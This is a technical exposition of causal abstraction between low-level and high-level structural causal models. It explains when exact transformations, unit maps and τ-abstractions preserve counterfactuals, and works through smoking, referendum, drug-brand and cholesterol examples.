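| Cancer without smoking? | Cancer with smoking? | Low-level share | High-level share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.052 | 0.034 |
| Yes | No | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| No | Yes | 0.288 | 0.306 |
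| No | No | 0.612 | 0.594 |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 0.1, and the first and third add up to 0.34. Experiments on smoking measure these two sums but not the joint probability in the first row, which is 0.052 in one model and 0.034 in the other.

The low-level figure is higher because 20 per cent of the population have lungs that stay free of tar even if they smoke. For them, U_C1 determines the outcome in both cases, so the two outcomes are always the same. If their two outcomes were independent, they would contribute 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 to the first row. They actually contribute 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the difference of 0.018 accounts for the whole gap. The high-level model has no variable for tar, and with independent noise terms it treats everyone's two outcomes as independent.

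The answer to our question can also take values other than 0.9. If t is the probability of cancer under both settings, the answer is 1 − t/0.34, and the bounds for two binary outcomes allow any t from 0 to 0.1. The answer ranges from 0.706, if everyone who would get cancer without smoking would also get it with smoking, to 1, if nobody would get cancer both ways. Every value in this range is the answer in some two-variable model that is an exact transformation of the same smoking chain. Observing who smokes and who has cancer does not narrow the range here, because the observed rates in each group equal the experimental ones.

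A low-level experiment that also recorded tar would narrow the range somewhat. If smoking affects cancer only through tar, a person who smokes, has no tar and gets cancer would also have had cancer without smoking. Such people make up 2 per cent of those made to smoke, so t must be at least 0.02 and the answer at most 0.941. The high-level model leaves out tar, so it lacks the evidence that rules out the top of the range.

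### Repairing the high-level model

We can fix the high-level counterfactuals by letting V_0 and V_1 depend on each other. We keep the equations and give the pair (V_0, V_1) the low-level shares from the table, which are 0.052 for (1, 1), 0.048 for (1, 0), 0.288 for (0, 1) and 0.612 for (0, 0). V_0 still equals 1 with probability 0.1 and V_1 with probability 0.34, so the distribution of results in every experiment stays the same. The correlation between V_0 and V_1 is only about 0.13. Among smokers with cancer, the share who would have been free of it had they not smoked is now 0.288/0.34, or 0.847, which is the correct value. Every other counterfactual about smoking and cancer is also correct, because S is still independent of the pair and the response types have the correct shares.

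Rubenstein and colleagues allow exogenous variables to be dependent. Their theorem on dropping variables requires this, because removing a common cause of two variables usually makes their noise dependent. The dependence in the smoking model is milder because V_0 and V_1 both affect only C, so we could merge them into a single noise variable with four values. Assuming that different variables have independent noise would therefore not have distinguished the original model from the repaired one.

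We could also have avoided the problem by deriving the high-level model differently. If we substitute the equation for T into the equation for C, we get

C = U_C1 if S · U_T = 0, and C = U_C2 otherwise.

This model omits T but keeps U_T, U_C1 and U_C2. Each person is still the same unit, with the same outcome under every intervention on S, so all the counterfactuals are preserved. This is the natural way to drop a variable when the low-level equations are available. Someone who instead starts from the table of cancer rates and adds independent noise terms to reproduce it gets the original high-level model, which the definition of an exact transformation also accepts.

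The value 0.052 also had to come from the low-level equations, because no experiment on smoking and cancer would have produced it. The repair therefore relies on knowledge of how the low-level units behave, which the definition of an exact transformation does not require.

### Two unrelated models that transform into each other

Beckers and Halpern show that any two models, even unrelated ones such as the smoking chain and the referendum, can be set up to satisfy the definition. In each model, one unit has probability 1 and only the empty intervention is allowed. The unit might be a non-smoker without cancer in the smoking chain, and an electorate that saw no advertisement and rejected the proposition in the referendum. The map τ sends every state of the smoking chain to the one state that occurs in the referendum, and a second map does the same in the opposite direction.

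The defining equation now has to hold for only one intervention, and it does. The smoking chain is in its only state with probability 1, τ maps that state to the referendum's only state, and the referendum is in that state with probability 1. The same holds in reverse. Although one model is about lungs and the other about votes, each is an exact transformation of the other.

This failure differs from the one in the smoking example, where the two models disagreed about a counterfactual that both could express with allowed interventions. Here the models agree on all such counterfactuals, because every allowed intervention has a certain outcome, which makes the joint distribution of those outcomes certain too. For this reason, Ibeling and Icard use fully deterministic models as their simplest case of experiments that settle all counterfactuals. But the equation compares almost nothing, so we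 could freely change what the referendum model implies about advertisements that did not run, or about other electorates, without affecting the result.

Beckers and Halpern trace this to the choice of distribution. A high-level model can behave arbitrarily in any unit that does not lead to a state with positive probability under some allowed low-level intervention. The low-level model constrains the high-level model less as we allow fewer interventions and as fewer units have positive probability.

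Requiring τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state comes from at least one low-level state, would rule out the example, because its constant map reaches only one high-level state. Lorenz and Tull include this requirement in their version of exact transformation and regard it as essential to any abstraction, causal or not. But it doesn't fix the smoking model. There τ only deletes tar, so it already reaches all four combinations of smoking and cancer, and the high-level counterfactual is still wrong.

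Even at layer two, an exact transformation does not guarantee that the high-level interventions correctly describe actions in the world. The equation only relates two models to each other under a chosen list of interventions and a chosen ω. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which an exact transformation turns a model that is valid for interventions into one that is not.

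Beckers and Halpern first require that, for every distribution over the low-level units, some high-level distribution makes the transformation exact, so the definition no longer relies on one convenient distribution. They state that this rules out the two unrelated models, but the constant map still meets the requirement. That map sends every low-level state to the one chosen high-level state, whatever the low-level distribution, and the high-level model can always match this by giving its chosen unit probability 1. Excluding the example requires the surjectivity condition on τ, which they add in a later definition.

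## When does a mapping between exogenous variables carry counterfactuals across?

A unit map τ_U, which takes low-level units to high-level ones, carries counterfactuals across if it meets two conditions. Each low-level unit and its high-level counterpart must have matching outcomes under every allowed intervention, and the high-level distribution must be the pushforward of the low-level one under the same map. All joint counterfactuals over the allowed interventions then agree. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions guarantee that the units match but do not specify the high-level distribution, so a high-level model can satisfy the strictest of them and still have the wrong counterfactuals.

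### From every distribution to every unit

An exact transformation relates one low-level distribution to one high-level distribution. To strengthen this notion, Beckers and Halpern first remove the distributions from the models, leaving only the variables, equations and allowed interventions. M_H is then a *uniform transformation* of M_L if, for every distribution P_L over the low-level units, some distribution P_H over the high-level units makes the transformation exact. P_H may depend on P_L, but τ and ω are fixed.

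"Every distribution" includes those that put all the probability on a single unit. These distributions turn an interventional test into a unit-by-unit one, although no real population has such a distribution. If u has probability 1, the low-level outcome of an intervention i is M_L(u, i), which τ maps to a single high-level state. Exactness then requires M_H to be in that state with probability 1 under ω(i).

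The proof uses this to build a unit map:

1. Pick a low-level unit u, give it probability 1, and take a P_H that makes the transformation exact. The same P_H must work for all allowed interventions at once.
2. For each allowed intervention i, collect the high-level units v for which M_H(v, ω(i)) = τ(M_L(u, i)). By exactness, this set has probability 1 under P_H.
3. If there are only countably many allowed interventions, the units that belong to all of these sets also have probability 1 together. At least one such unit must therefore exist.
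4. Choose any one of them and call it τ_U(u).

Repeating this for every u gives a map such that, for every low-level unit u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

Beckers and Halpern call such a map *compatible* with τ, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* calls this kind of agreement "pointwise counterfactual consistency". This agreement is the commuting square applied to single units instead of populations.

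Beckers and Halpern show that if M_H is a uniform transformation of M_L and the allowed interventions are countable, there is a single map τ_U such that, for every P_L, we can take P_H to be the pushforward of P_L under τ_U (Proposition 3.6). They also prove the converse, so M_H is a uniform transformation of M_L if and only if a compatible map exists (Theorem 3.8).

The theorem's statement omits the countability assumption, but its proof relies on the proposition, and the theorem can fail without the assumption. Let X be a number between 0 and 1, and let the allowed interventions set X to any such number. In the low-level model, Y is always 0. In the high-level model, Y = 1 if X equals an exogenous number V, and Y = 0 otherwise. If V is uniformly distributed, it has probability 0 of equalling any particular value of X, so Y is 0 with probability 1 under every allowed intervention, and the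 transformation is exact for every P_L. However, each high-level unit has one intervention that makes Y equal 1, which is setting X to that unit's V. No low-level unit behaves like this, so no compatible map exists.

The countability condition matters little in practice. Models with finitely many variables and values have finitely many interventions. Even in the example, counterfactual questions that compare finitely many interventions get the right answers, because V almost never equals any of the values involved. The converse of the theorem does not need countability. In the example that averages two groups of variables, the allowed interventions set variables to arbitrary real numbers, but we can still write down a unit map that averages the noise terms.

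### The transfer result

Suppose that τ_U is compatible and that P_H is the pushforward of P_L under it. Let i and j be allowed interventions, and let s and t be high-level states. Then

P_H{v : M_H(v, ω(i)) = s and M_H(v, ω(j)) = t}

= P_L{u : M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) = s and M_H(τ_U(u), ω(j)) = t}

= P_L{u : τ(M_L(u, i)) = s and τ(M_L(u, j)) = t}.

The first equality holds because drawing v from P_H is equivalent to drawing u from P_L and applying τ_U. The second follows from applying compatibility to each condition. The top line is the joint counterfactual probability in the high-level model, as in Xia and Bareinboim's formula, and the bottom line is the corresponding low-level probability after translation by τ.

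We can add more interventions in the same way. Conditional probabilities are ratios of joint ones, so the result also covers questions that condition on evidence, as long as the high-level variables can express that evidence. One such question is whether an electorate that rejected the proposition without advertisements would have passed it with one. Beckers and Halpern do the calculation for one intervention at a time, which is all that exactness requires.

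The smoking example shows the result at work. There τ deletes tar, and the high-level variables V_0 and V_1 determine whether a person gets cancer without and with smoking. A compatible unit map is

V_S = U_S, V_0 = U_C1, and V_1 = U_C1 if U_T = 0, or U_C2 if U_T = 1.

The high-level equations were therefore correct, and the faulty model's only error was to draw V_0 and V_1 independently. Under the pushforward, V_0 and V_1 both equal 1 with probability 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.052, as in the repaired model.

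A unit map can also discard a lot of information. In the referendum, with its four combinations of advertisements, each voter has 16 possible response types, so a group of 33 voters has 16³³, or about 5 × 10³⁹, possible settings. The high-level model needs only the group's total votes under each combination, which leaves 34⁴, or about 1.3 million, settings. The map from the voters' response types to these totals is compatible, so it preserves every counterfactual about the totals. Lorenz and Tull's version of the example instead makes each group's high-level exogenous variable the full list of its voters' exogenous variables. That also works, but it doesn't reduce the number of exogenous settings.

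The high-level unit does have to keep the four totals together, because their separate distributions do not determine the joint one.

Beckers and Halpern prove that composing two uniform transformations gives another uniform transformation. If the unit map at each step also pushes its distribution forward, counterfactuals carry across the whole chain, for example from voters to groups to the winner.

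### Several high-level units for one low-level unit

The last step of the proof picks τ_U(u) arbitrarily from the high-level units that match u. The choice makes no difference to counterfactuals over the allowed interventions. If v and v′ both match u, then for every allowed i,

M_H(v, ω(i)) = τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(v′, ω(i)).

The two candidates have the same outcome under every allowed high-level intervention, so they have the same response type. Swapping one for the other therefore does not change any joint probability.

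The low-level and high-level models can have different outcomes under interventions outside the allowed set. Suppose a switch X closes a relay Y, which lights a lamp Z. The low-level equations are X = U, Y = X and Z = Y. The high-level model has the same endogenous variables and the same equations for X and Y, but Z = Y only if Y = X; otherwise Z equals a second exogenous variable, W. We allow only interventions on X, and τ and ω are identity maps.

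The relay then always follows the switch, so W never affects the lamp. A low-level unit with U = 1 therefore matches both high-level units with U = 1, whether W is 0 or 1. If someone had held the relay closed while the switch was off, the lamp would have been on in the low-level model, but in the high-level model it would have been on only if W = 1. The high-level probability therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of units and can take any value from 0 to 1. Compatibility does not constrain this probability, because it involves an intervention on the relay.

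The same example shows that P_H need not be the pushforward. If W is a fair coin, every counterfactual about the switch is still correct, even if no function of U is a fair coin. When the equations are compatible, the counterfactuals over the allowed interventions agree exactly when P_H gives each response type the same probability as the pushforward does.

Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, define abstraction without a unit map. They apply τ to the low-level model's whole counterfactual distribution and require the result to be the high-level model's counterfactual distribution. Their definition also covers models that list potential outcomes without any structural equations. Since the definition itself requires the counterfactuals to agree, we don't have to prove separately that they do. A unit map lets us check this agreement by comparing the equations one unit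 at a time and then comparing a single pair of distributions.

### Deriving the intervention map from τ

The transfer result compares i with whatever intervention ω assigns to it, so a strange ω can make the agreement worthless. Beckers and Halpern show this with two models that have the same binary variables, X1 and X2. In the copying model, X1 = U1 and X2 = X1. In the separate model, X1 = U1 and X2 = U2, so neither variable affects the other. We allow the copying model only interventions that set X1 to some value x, and the separate model only those that set both variables to the same x.

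Suppose ω matches "set X1 to x" in one model with "set both variables to x" in the other. Both variables then equal x in both models, and if τ is the identity, each model is a uniform transformation of the other. The counterfactuals over these interventions agree, as the transfer result guarantees, but changing X1 would change X2 in only one of the models.

Beckers and Halpern instead calculate ω from τ. A low-level intervention i sets some variables to particular values, and τ maps the set of all low-level states with those values to a set of high-level states. If this second set consists of exactly the high-level states with the values set by some high-level intervention, that intervention is ω_τ(i). There is at most one such intervention, and if there is none, ω_τ(i) is undefined.

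The referendum has examples of both cases:

- Forcing all 33 votes in the first group, 20 of them to yes, leaves every high-level state whose first total is 20. ω_τ maps this intervention to "set the first total to 20".
- Forcing only voter 3 to vote yes has no high-level counterpart, as we saw earlier, so ω_τ is undefined.

If τ is the identity, so is ω_τ, and the copying model and the separate model are no longer uniform transformations of each other.

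M_H is a *τ-abstraction* of M_L if

- τ is surjective;
- there is a surjective unit map τ_U compatible with τ;
- the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the images of the allowed low-level ones under ω_τ.

A further example shows why τ has to be surjective. Any model can be enlarged by adding a high-level variable X* that affects all the others, so that the original equations hold when X* = 1 and the variables behave arbitrarily when X* = 0. If τ adds X* = 1 to every low-level state, the enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original, although its behaviour when X* = 0 corresponds to nothing at the low level. Requiring τ to be surjective excludes this model, because no low-level state maps to X* = 0. Requiring τ_U to be surjective likewise ensures that every high-level unit behaves like some low-level unit under the allowed interventions.

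The proof of the transfer result doesn't use either surjectivity condition or depend on how we chose ω. These conditions ensure that the high-level model is a coarser description and that its interventions correspond to suitable low-level ones. Beckers has since sketched a generalisation in which τ acts on exogenous and endogenous variables together, so the unit map is no longer a separate object.

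A τ-abstraction can still exclude many high-level interventions. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, where the high-level model records the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so if 4,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half must contain at least 1,500 black pixels. No intervention on the pixels corresponds to setting the upper count and leaving the left count free to take any value; we can only set both counts together. The guarantee therefore does not cover a question about what would have happened if only the upper count had been different.

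A *strong τ-abstraction* removes this limitation. It allows every low-level intervention for which ω_τ is defined and requires their images to include every high-level intervention. If the distribution is also the pushforward, the transfer result covers all of the high-level model's counterfactuals. The lamp model would not be a strong τ-abstraction, because matching under interventions on the relay would force the lamp to follow the relay in every unit.

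A *constructive abstraction* is a strong τ-abstraction in which each high-level variable depends on its own separate cluster of low-level variables. Some low-level variables may belong to no cluster, such as tar in the smoking example. Clusters make it easy to find a low-level version of any high-level intervention. For each high-level variable we want to set, we set all the variables in its cluster to values that τ maps to the desired value. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice. They also conjecture that, under minor technical conditions, every strong τ-abstraction is constructive.

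Lorenz and Tull also use the term "constructive abstraction", but they place it at layer two of Pearl's hierarchy and define a separate "counterfactual abstraction" at layer three. They do this because their definition of constructive abstraction compares the two models at each setting of the inputs, and exogenous variables need not be inputs. In the referendum example, they treat the exogenous variables as inputs, so the comparison is unit by unit. If the exogenous variables are inside the model with their own distribution, there are no inputs left to fix, and the definition compares only interventional distributions. So an abstraction called "constructive" may or may not have a unit map.

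### The right equations with the wrong distribution

The unit-by-unit match concerns equations, and a correct set of equations can come with an incorrect distribution. We can show this by rewriting the two coin models, in which a treatment either affects nobody or reverses everybody's outcome, with one shared set of equations:

X = U_X,
Y = R_0 if X = 0, and Y = R_1 if X = 1.

The exogenous variables R_0 and R_1 are the patient's outcomes without and with the treatment. U_X is a fair coin, independent of them. The models now differ only in the joint distribution of R_0 and R_1.

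| R_0, R_1 | Low-level probability | High-level probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Let τ, τ_U and ω all be the identity. The two models have the same equations, so they match in every unit and under every intervention. They form a strong and constructive τ-abstraction. The transformation is still exact, and the models still have opposite counterfactuals.

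This does not contradict the transfer result, because the identity map pushes the low-level distribution forward to itself, and the high-level model has a different distribution. No other compatible map yields the high-level distribution either, because it would have to send patients who recover either way to patients who recover either way, and the high-level distribution gives those patients probability 0.

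The referendum is a less extreme case. Suppose the voting probabilities are the same as before, 0.4 without the advertisement and 0.6 with it, and the advertisement never turns a yes into a no, so it can never lower a group's total. Now suppose a modeller keeps the correct high-level equations and the correct distribution of each total, but draws the two totals independently. The high-level model still gives the right result for every experiment on the advertisement. But in about 4 per cent of electorates, the advertisement would reduce the group's yes vote, which is impossible in the low-level model.

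*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends τ-abstraction to probabilistic models with a definition that compares only interventional distributions. As a step towards approximate abstraction, it also defines a distance between two such models. This distance is the smallest expected mismatch between units under the worst allowed intervention, minimized over unit maps that push P_L forward to P_H. By Proposition 4.5, the distance is zero exactly when there is a τ-abstraction.

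The coin models are a counterexample to half of that proposition. They meet the definition, but any map that turns the low-level distribution into the high-level one must send patients whose outcome is the same with or without treatment to patients whose outcome changes with treatment. Each patient and their counterpart then have different outcomes under exactly one of the two interventions, so under at least one intervention, at least half of the population is mismatched. If we count a mismatch in Y as a distance of 1, the models are at least 1/2 apart. The other half of the proposition is correct, since a distance of zero implies that the interventional distributions agree. A distance of zero also meets both conditions for transferring counterfactuals, because it requires that units match and that the map produces the right distribution.

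Beckers and Halpern's definition of "equivalence" has a similar issue. They call two probabilistic models with the same variables equivalent if every causal formula has the same probability in both. A causal formula describes what would be true under an intervention, for example that Y would be 1 and Z would be 0 if X were set to 1. Each formula contains only one intervention, so none can state that a patient would recover with the treatment and die without it. Read literally, the definition makes the two coin models equivalent.

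This problem does not affect the main use they make of equivalence, which is to prove that every probabilistic model has an equivalent one in which each endogenous variable depends on its own exogenous variable. The construction gives each endogenous variable a copy of the entire original unit and makes all the copies identical with probability 1. Each new unit that can occur then behaves like one of the original units under every intervention. The new model therefore has the same counterfactuals as the original, although the definition of equivalence does not require this.

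### When no unit map exists

In the coin models, we could correct the counterfactuals by changing P_H. In other cases, no high-level model with the given τ and ω has the right counterfactuals, even though the transformation is exact.

Suppose a clinic stocks two brands of a drug, X = 0 and X = 1, and recovery is Y = X xor U, where U is a fair coin independent of X. Half the patients recover only on brand 0, and the other half only on brand 1. The map τ drops X and keeps only recovery, which the high-level model describes with the equation Y = V, where V is a fair coin.

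Choosing a brand does not rule out either value of Y, so ω_τ maps setting X to 0, setting X to 1 and doing nothing all to the empty high-level intervention. Half of the patients recover in each of the three cases and in the high-level model, so the transformation is exact.

But every patient's outcome changes with the brand. For a patient with U = 0, Y is 0 on brand 0 and 1 on brand 1. A compatible map would have to assign this patient a high-level unit in which Y is both 0 and 1 without any intervention, which is impossible. In the low-level model, the probability that a patient would have the same outcome on both brands is 0. In the high-level model, it is 1 whatever the equations or the distribution of V, because both brands translate to the empty intervention.

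Requiring the transformation to work for every distribution excludes this example. If U = 0 for everybody, nobody recovers on brand 0 and everybody recovers on brand 1, and one high-level intervention cannot have both results. The same problem arises at a clinic where 60 per cent of patients have U = 1, because 60 per cent would recover on brand 0 and 40 per cent on brand 1. The original transformation was exact only because the two groups of patients were the same size.

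Beckers and Halpern give an example of a missing unit map that does not depend on such a balance. The low-level model has variables for an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model has variables for its kinetic and potential energy. Any positive mass is compatible with any pair of energies, given a suitable velocity and height, so ω_τ maps every intervention on mass to the empty intervention. But doubling the mass of a 1-kilogram object moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre doubles both energies. Even a comparison of populations would normally reveal this conflict, because changing the mass changes the distribution of energies.

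If ω maps two interventions to the same high-level intervention, a unit map can exist only if every low-level unit has the same high-level outcome under both. Beckers and colleagues use a version of this condition that also applies to pairs of low-level units with the same high-level counterpart. This version, together with a condition that prevents causal loops, determines whether any high-level equations can fit a proposed unit map.

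Statisticians require the same of treatments that come in several versions. Ibeling and Icard discuss a model that merges doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 milligrams of aspirin into "took aspirin". The merger works if each person has the same outcome at every dose. They point out that this condition is the second half of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), a standard assumption about potential outcomes. The condition could fail even if all four doses relieve the same share of headaches, because different people might respond to different doses.

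When the condition fails, we can keep more detail at the high level or allow fewer interventions. In the falling-object example, Beckers and Halpern exclude interventions that set only the mass, and a τ-abstraction then exists. If we similarly exclude interventions on the brand in the clinic example, we can let V be each patient's actual outcome, and a compatible map exists. However, the high-level model is then not guaranteed to determine whether a patient would have recovered on the other brand.

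## Which counterfactual queries can be asked at the high level?

A counterfactual query has a high-level counterpart if it doesn't distinguish between low-level values that τ merges. We can then answer it with the high-level model, but the answer has a clear low-level meaning only if the merged values have the same effects. Suppose a high-level model of the clinic with two brands records whether a patient took the drug, but not which brand. The question "would this patient have recovered with the drug?" can then have two answers, one for each brand, even if we know the whole low-level model.

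Beckers and Halpern define abstraction as a relation between two whole models. Xia and Bareinboim compare the models one query at a time, so a coarse model can be an abstraction for some queries but not others.

### Clusters of variables and values

Xia and Bareinboim build τ in two steps. They first sort the low-level variables into clusters, each of which becomes one high-level variable. In their nutrition study, the low-level variables are the restaurant, the dish, its carbohydrate, fat and protein, and the customer's body mass index (BMI). The three nutrients form one cluster, the dish and the BMI each have their own, and the restaurant belongs to none, so τ drops it.

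The second step groups the values of each cluster. Two combinations of nutrients have the same high-level value if they contain the same number of calories, given by 4C + 9F + 4P for C, F and P grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein. For example, 9 grams of protein and 4 grams of fat each become 36 calories.

The clusters must also have a causal order. Suppose a doctor gives a first dose, checks the patient's symptoms, and uses them to decide on a second dose. If we merged the two doses into one variable, that variable and the symptoms would affect each other, creating a causal loop.

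These clusters determine which questions we can ask at the high level. We cannot ask whether a customer's BMI would have been lower if she had eaten at another restaurant, because τ drops the restaurant. We also cannot ask about a single nutrient, because each nutrient is only part of a cluster.

Merging low-level values into one high-level value causes no difficulty for outcomes. The probability that a dish has 36 calories is the sum of the probabilities of all the nutrient combinations with 36 calories. There is no similar sum for interventions. "Serve 9 grams of protein" and "serve 4 grams of fat" are separate low-level interventions, but both translate to "serve 36 calories", so the high-level model gives the same answer for both.

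### Consistency for a single query

Let A and B be clusters, and let i and j be low-level interventions that set whole clusters. The intervention map ω replaces each value they set with its high-level value. M_H is *Q-τ consistent* with M_L for the query Q on the left-hand side if

P_L(τ(A_i) = a, τ(B_j) = b, …) = P_H(A_ω(i) = a, B_ω(j) = b, …).

We compute the left side by finding the low-level outcomes for each unit and then translating them. We compute the right side directly from the high-level model. M_H is consistent on a layer if the equation holds for every query in that layer that has a counterpart. For layer two, this is the equation for an exact transformation where the allowed interventions are those on whole clusters.

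Xia and Bareinboim illustrate partial consistency with a cancer drug that patients take in two doses, A and B. R records whether a patient is wealthy, and Y records recovery:

R = U_R,
A = R xor U_A,
B = (R and A) xor U_B,
Y = (A and B and U_R) xor U_Y.

The exogenous variables are independent. U_R equals 1 with probability 0.5, U_A and U_B with probability 0.2, and U_Y with probability 0.1. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and only they benefit from doing so. The high-level model drops wealth and merges the doses into a single treatment X, which equals 1 if a patient takes both doses and 0 otherwise.

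In the low-level model, 34 per cent of patients take both doses, and 94 per cent of those patients are wealthy. The recovery rate among all patients who take both doses is 0.853. If everyone had to take both doses, 90 per cent of wealthy patients and 10 per cent of the others would recover, so the overall recovery rate would be 0.5.

Xia and Bareinboim first consider a high-level model that reproduces the observed rates. It sets X to 1 with probability 0.34, and patients recover with probability 0.853 if X = 1 and 0.1 if X = 0, whatever the reason for their treatment. This model is consistent on all of layer one. But it predicts a recovery rate of 0.853 if everyone had to take both doses, when the correct rate is 0.5. Its prediction for withholding the treatment, 0.1, is correct, so it is consistent for some interventional queries and not for others. Xia and Bareinboim give two more high-level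 models that fit the same observations but predict recovery rates of 0.95 and 0.29 under compulsory treatment.

We can extend the example to layer three by asking what fraction of the patients who took both doses and recovered would not have recovered otherwise. Out of every 1,000 patients, 290 took both doses and recovered. Two of these would have recovered anyway, so the answer is 288/290, or 0.993.

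Observations and experiments together do not determine this number. They show that 34 of the 340 patients who took both doses would have recovered without them, but not which 34. The number is 256/290 if all 34 are among the 290 who recovered, 1 if none are, and somewhere in between otherwise.

| Question | Low-level model | High-level model fitted to observations | High-level models consistent on layers one and two |
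|---|---|---|---|
| What share of patients who took both doses recovered? | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| What share would recover if everyone took both doses? | 0.5 | 0.853 | 0.5 |
| What share of those who took both and recovered needed the treatment? | 0.993 | 0.9 | 0.883 to 1 |

### Consistency on all of layer three

Xia and Bareinboim connect their query-by-query approach to Beckers and Halpern's constructive τ-abstraction, in which each high-level variable depends on its own cluster and the models agree unit by unit. They assume that both models have no causal loops, that every endogenous variable has finitely many values, and that τ comes from clusters of variables and values. Their Proposition 1 then states that M_H is consistent with M_L on all of layer three if and only if there are two other models, M_L′ and M_H′, such that

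- M_L′ has the same counterfactual distributions as M_L;
- M_H′ has the same counterfactual distributions as M_H;
- M_H′ is a constructive τ-abstraction of M_L′.

M_H itself does not have to be a constructive abstraction of M_L. For instance, M_L might contain a unit of probability 0 whose behavior matches that of no unit in M_H. This unit would prevent M_H from being a constructive abstraction without affecting any probability.

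If the high-level distribution is the pushforward of the low-level one, then abstraction implies consistency by the transfer result for unit maps. Beckers and Halpern's definition does not require this condition, and without it the coin models with shared equations are a counterexample to this half of the proposition. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* adds the condition explicitly and describes it as part of the definition's intended meaning.

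To show the other direction, we construct the unit map. With finitely many variables and values, each model has finitely many response types. We rewrite both models so that their units are these types, and drop the types with probability 0. This leaves all counterfactual distributions unchanged. We then translate each low-level type's outcomes under every intervention into a list of high-level outcomes. Consistency on layer three covers complete lists of outcomes, so each translated list has the same probability in both models. Every low-level type therefore has a matching high-level type, and this matching is a unit map that pushes the low-level distribution forward to the high-level one.

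The construction would fail if a low-level type had different outcomes under two interventions with the same translation, but consistency rules this out too. Suppose that taking brand a and taking brand b both translate to "take the drug". The event "recovers on a but not on b" then translates to "recovers and does not recover with the drug", which has probability 0 in every high-level model. The low-level event must therefore also have probability 0.

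The proposition also needs a list of allowed low-level interventions that leaves out those on dropped variables. In the two-dose example, making everyone wealthy rules out no high-level state, so Beckers and Halpern's ω_τ translates it to the empty intervention, even though it would change how many patients take both doses. The definition of constructive abstraction restated in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* permits this omission because it requires only the high-level list to be complete.

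Suppose a high-level model is consistent on layer two but not on layer three. Rewriting its units cannot make it a constructive abstraction with the pushforward distribution unless the rewriting also changes its counterfactuals. The smoking model with independent noise terms is an example. Xia and Bareinboim also state an abstract version of the causal hierarchy theorem, under which a high-level model consistent on a lower layer is almost never consistent on a higher one. Matching more experiments therefore does not bring us closer to a constructive abstraction unless we also make assumptions about the mechanisms.

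### The abstract invariance condition

For some choices of clusters, no high-level model is consistent on layer three. Xia and Bareinboim identify the obstacle with the *abstract invariance condition*, which requires merged values to have the same downstream effects. Let f_C(v, u) be the value that the low-level equations give to cluster C in unit u when its inputs have the values in state v. The condition is that, for every unit u, every cluster C, and all low-level states v and v′ with τ(v) = τ(v′),

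τ(f_C(v, u)) = τ(f_C(v′, u)).

We have to substitute out dropped variables and links within a cluster before applying this formula, as Xia and Bareinboim do in the drug example. Otherwise that example would violate the condition, because a patient's wealth affects treatment and τ drops wealth.

Their example of a violation simplifies the cholesterol problem. LDL and HDL are each either high (1) or low (0), and heart disease is Y = (LDL and not HDL) xor U_Y, where U_Y equals 1 with probability 0.1. The risk of heart disease is 0.9 if only LDL is high and 0.1 if only HDL is high. Total cholesterol equals 1 in both cases, so P(Y = 1) in a high-level model would have to be both 0.9 and 0.1 when someone sets the total to 1.

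Taking the difference LDL − HDL instead of the sum solves the problem in this model, because the difference merges only "both low" with "both high", and in both cases Y = U_Y for every unit. Which values we should merge therefore depends on the equation for heart disease.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model consistent on all of layer three exists if and only if some low-level model with the same counterfactual distributions as M_L satisfies the condition. When M_L itself satisfies it, we can construct the high-level model directly. We keep the low-level exogenous variables and their distribution, feed any low-level representative of the high-level inputs into the low-level equations, and apply τ to the result. The choice of representative makes no difference, because all of them give the same output. For the two-dose drug, this gives

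Y = (X and U_R) xor U_Y.

Wealth is no longer an endogenous variable, but its exogenous source U_R still affects both X and Y. The new model gives the correct answers to all three questions in the table (0.853, 0.5 and 0.993).

Without knowledge of the mechanisms, we cannot be sure that any merger is safe. Xia and Bareinboim show that the condition is guaranteed for every low-level model only if τ merges no values. In the nutrition study, for example, BMI might depend only on protein, so 20 grams of protein and 20 grams of carbohydrate would have different effects although both contain 80 calories.

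In *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) use known invariances to justify mergers. An invariance is a transformation of a cluster's value, such as rotating an image, that does not change the output of any variable the cluster directly affects, in any unit. They merge any two values connected by a chain of such transformations. For example, we can merge a picture with its rotated copy if the outcome is whether the picture shows a cat or a dog, but the same merger violates the condition if the outcome is whether the animal is lying on its side.

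An invariance has to hold in every unit, so equal average effects are not enough to establish it, as with the aspirin doses. Kroeger and colleagues mention an earlier approach that uses a weaker condition, which can be verified from data but supports weaker inferences. The next example shows that the difference between the two conditions matters for counterfactuals.

### Keeping or redrawing the low-level value

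In the clinic with two brands, a and b, half the patients recover only on a and half only on b. Patients can now also go without the drug, in which case nobody recovers. Those who take the drug are equally likely to get either brand, regardless of which one they respond to. The high-level variable X equals 1 if a patient takes either brand and 0 otherwise.

In a trial, each brand would cure half the patients. The brands can be merged into a high-level model, Y = X ∧ V, where V is a fair coin independent of X, that is consistent on layers one and two. But the abstract invariance condition fails for every patient, and no high-level model is consistent on layer three. This is because the probability that a patient would recover on both a and b is 0, while its high-level counterpart, the probability that a patient would recover with the drug, must be 1/2 to match the trials.

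Suppose a patient took the drug and recovered. Whether they would have recovered if the clinic had made them take the drug depends on which brand they would have received. We could *keep* the brand they actually took, or *redraw* it by tossing the coin again.

| Patient responds to | Brand taken | Recovered? | Recovers if forced, brand kept? | Chance of recovery if forced, brand redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
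| a | a | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| a | b | No | No | 1/2 |
| b | a | No | No | 1/2 |
| b | b | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |

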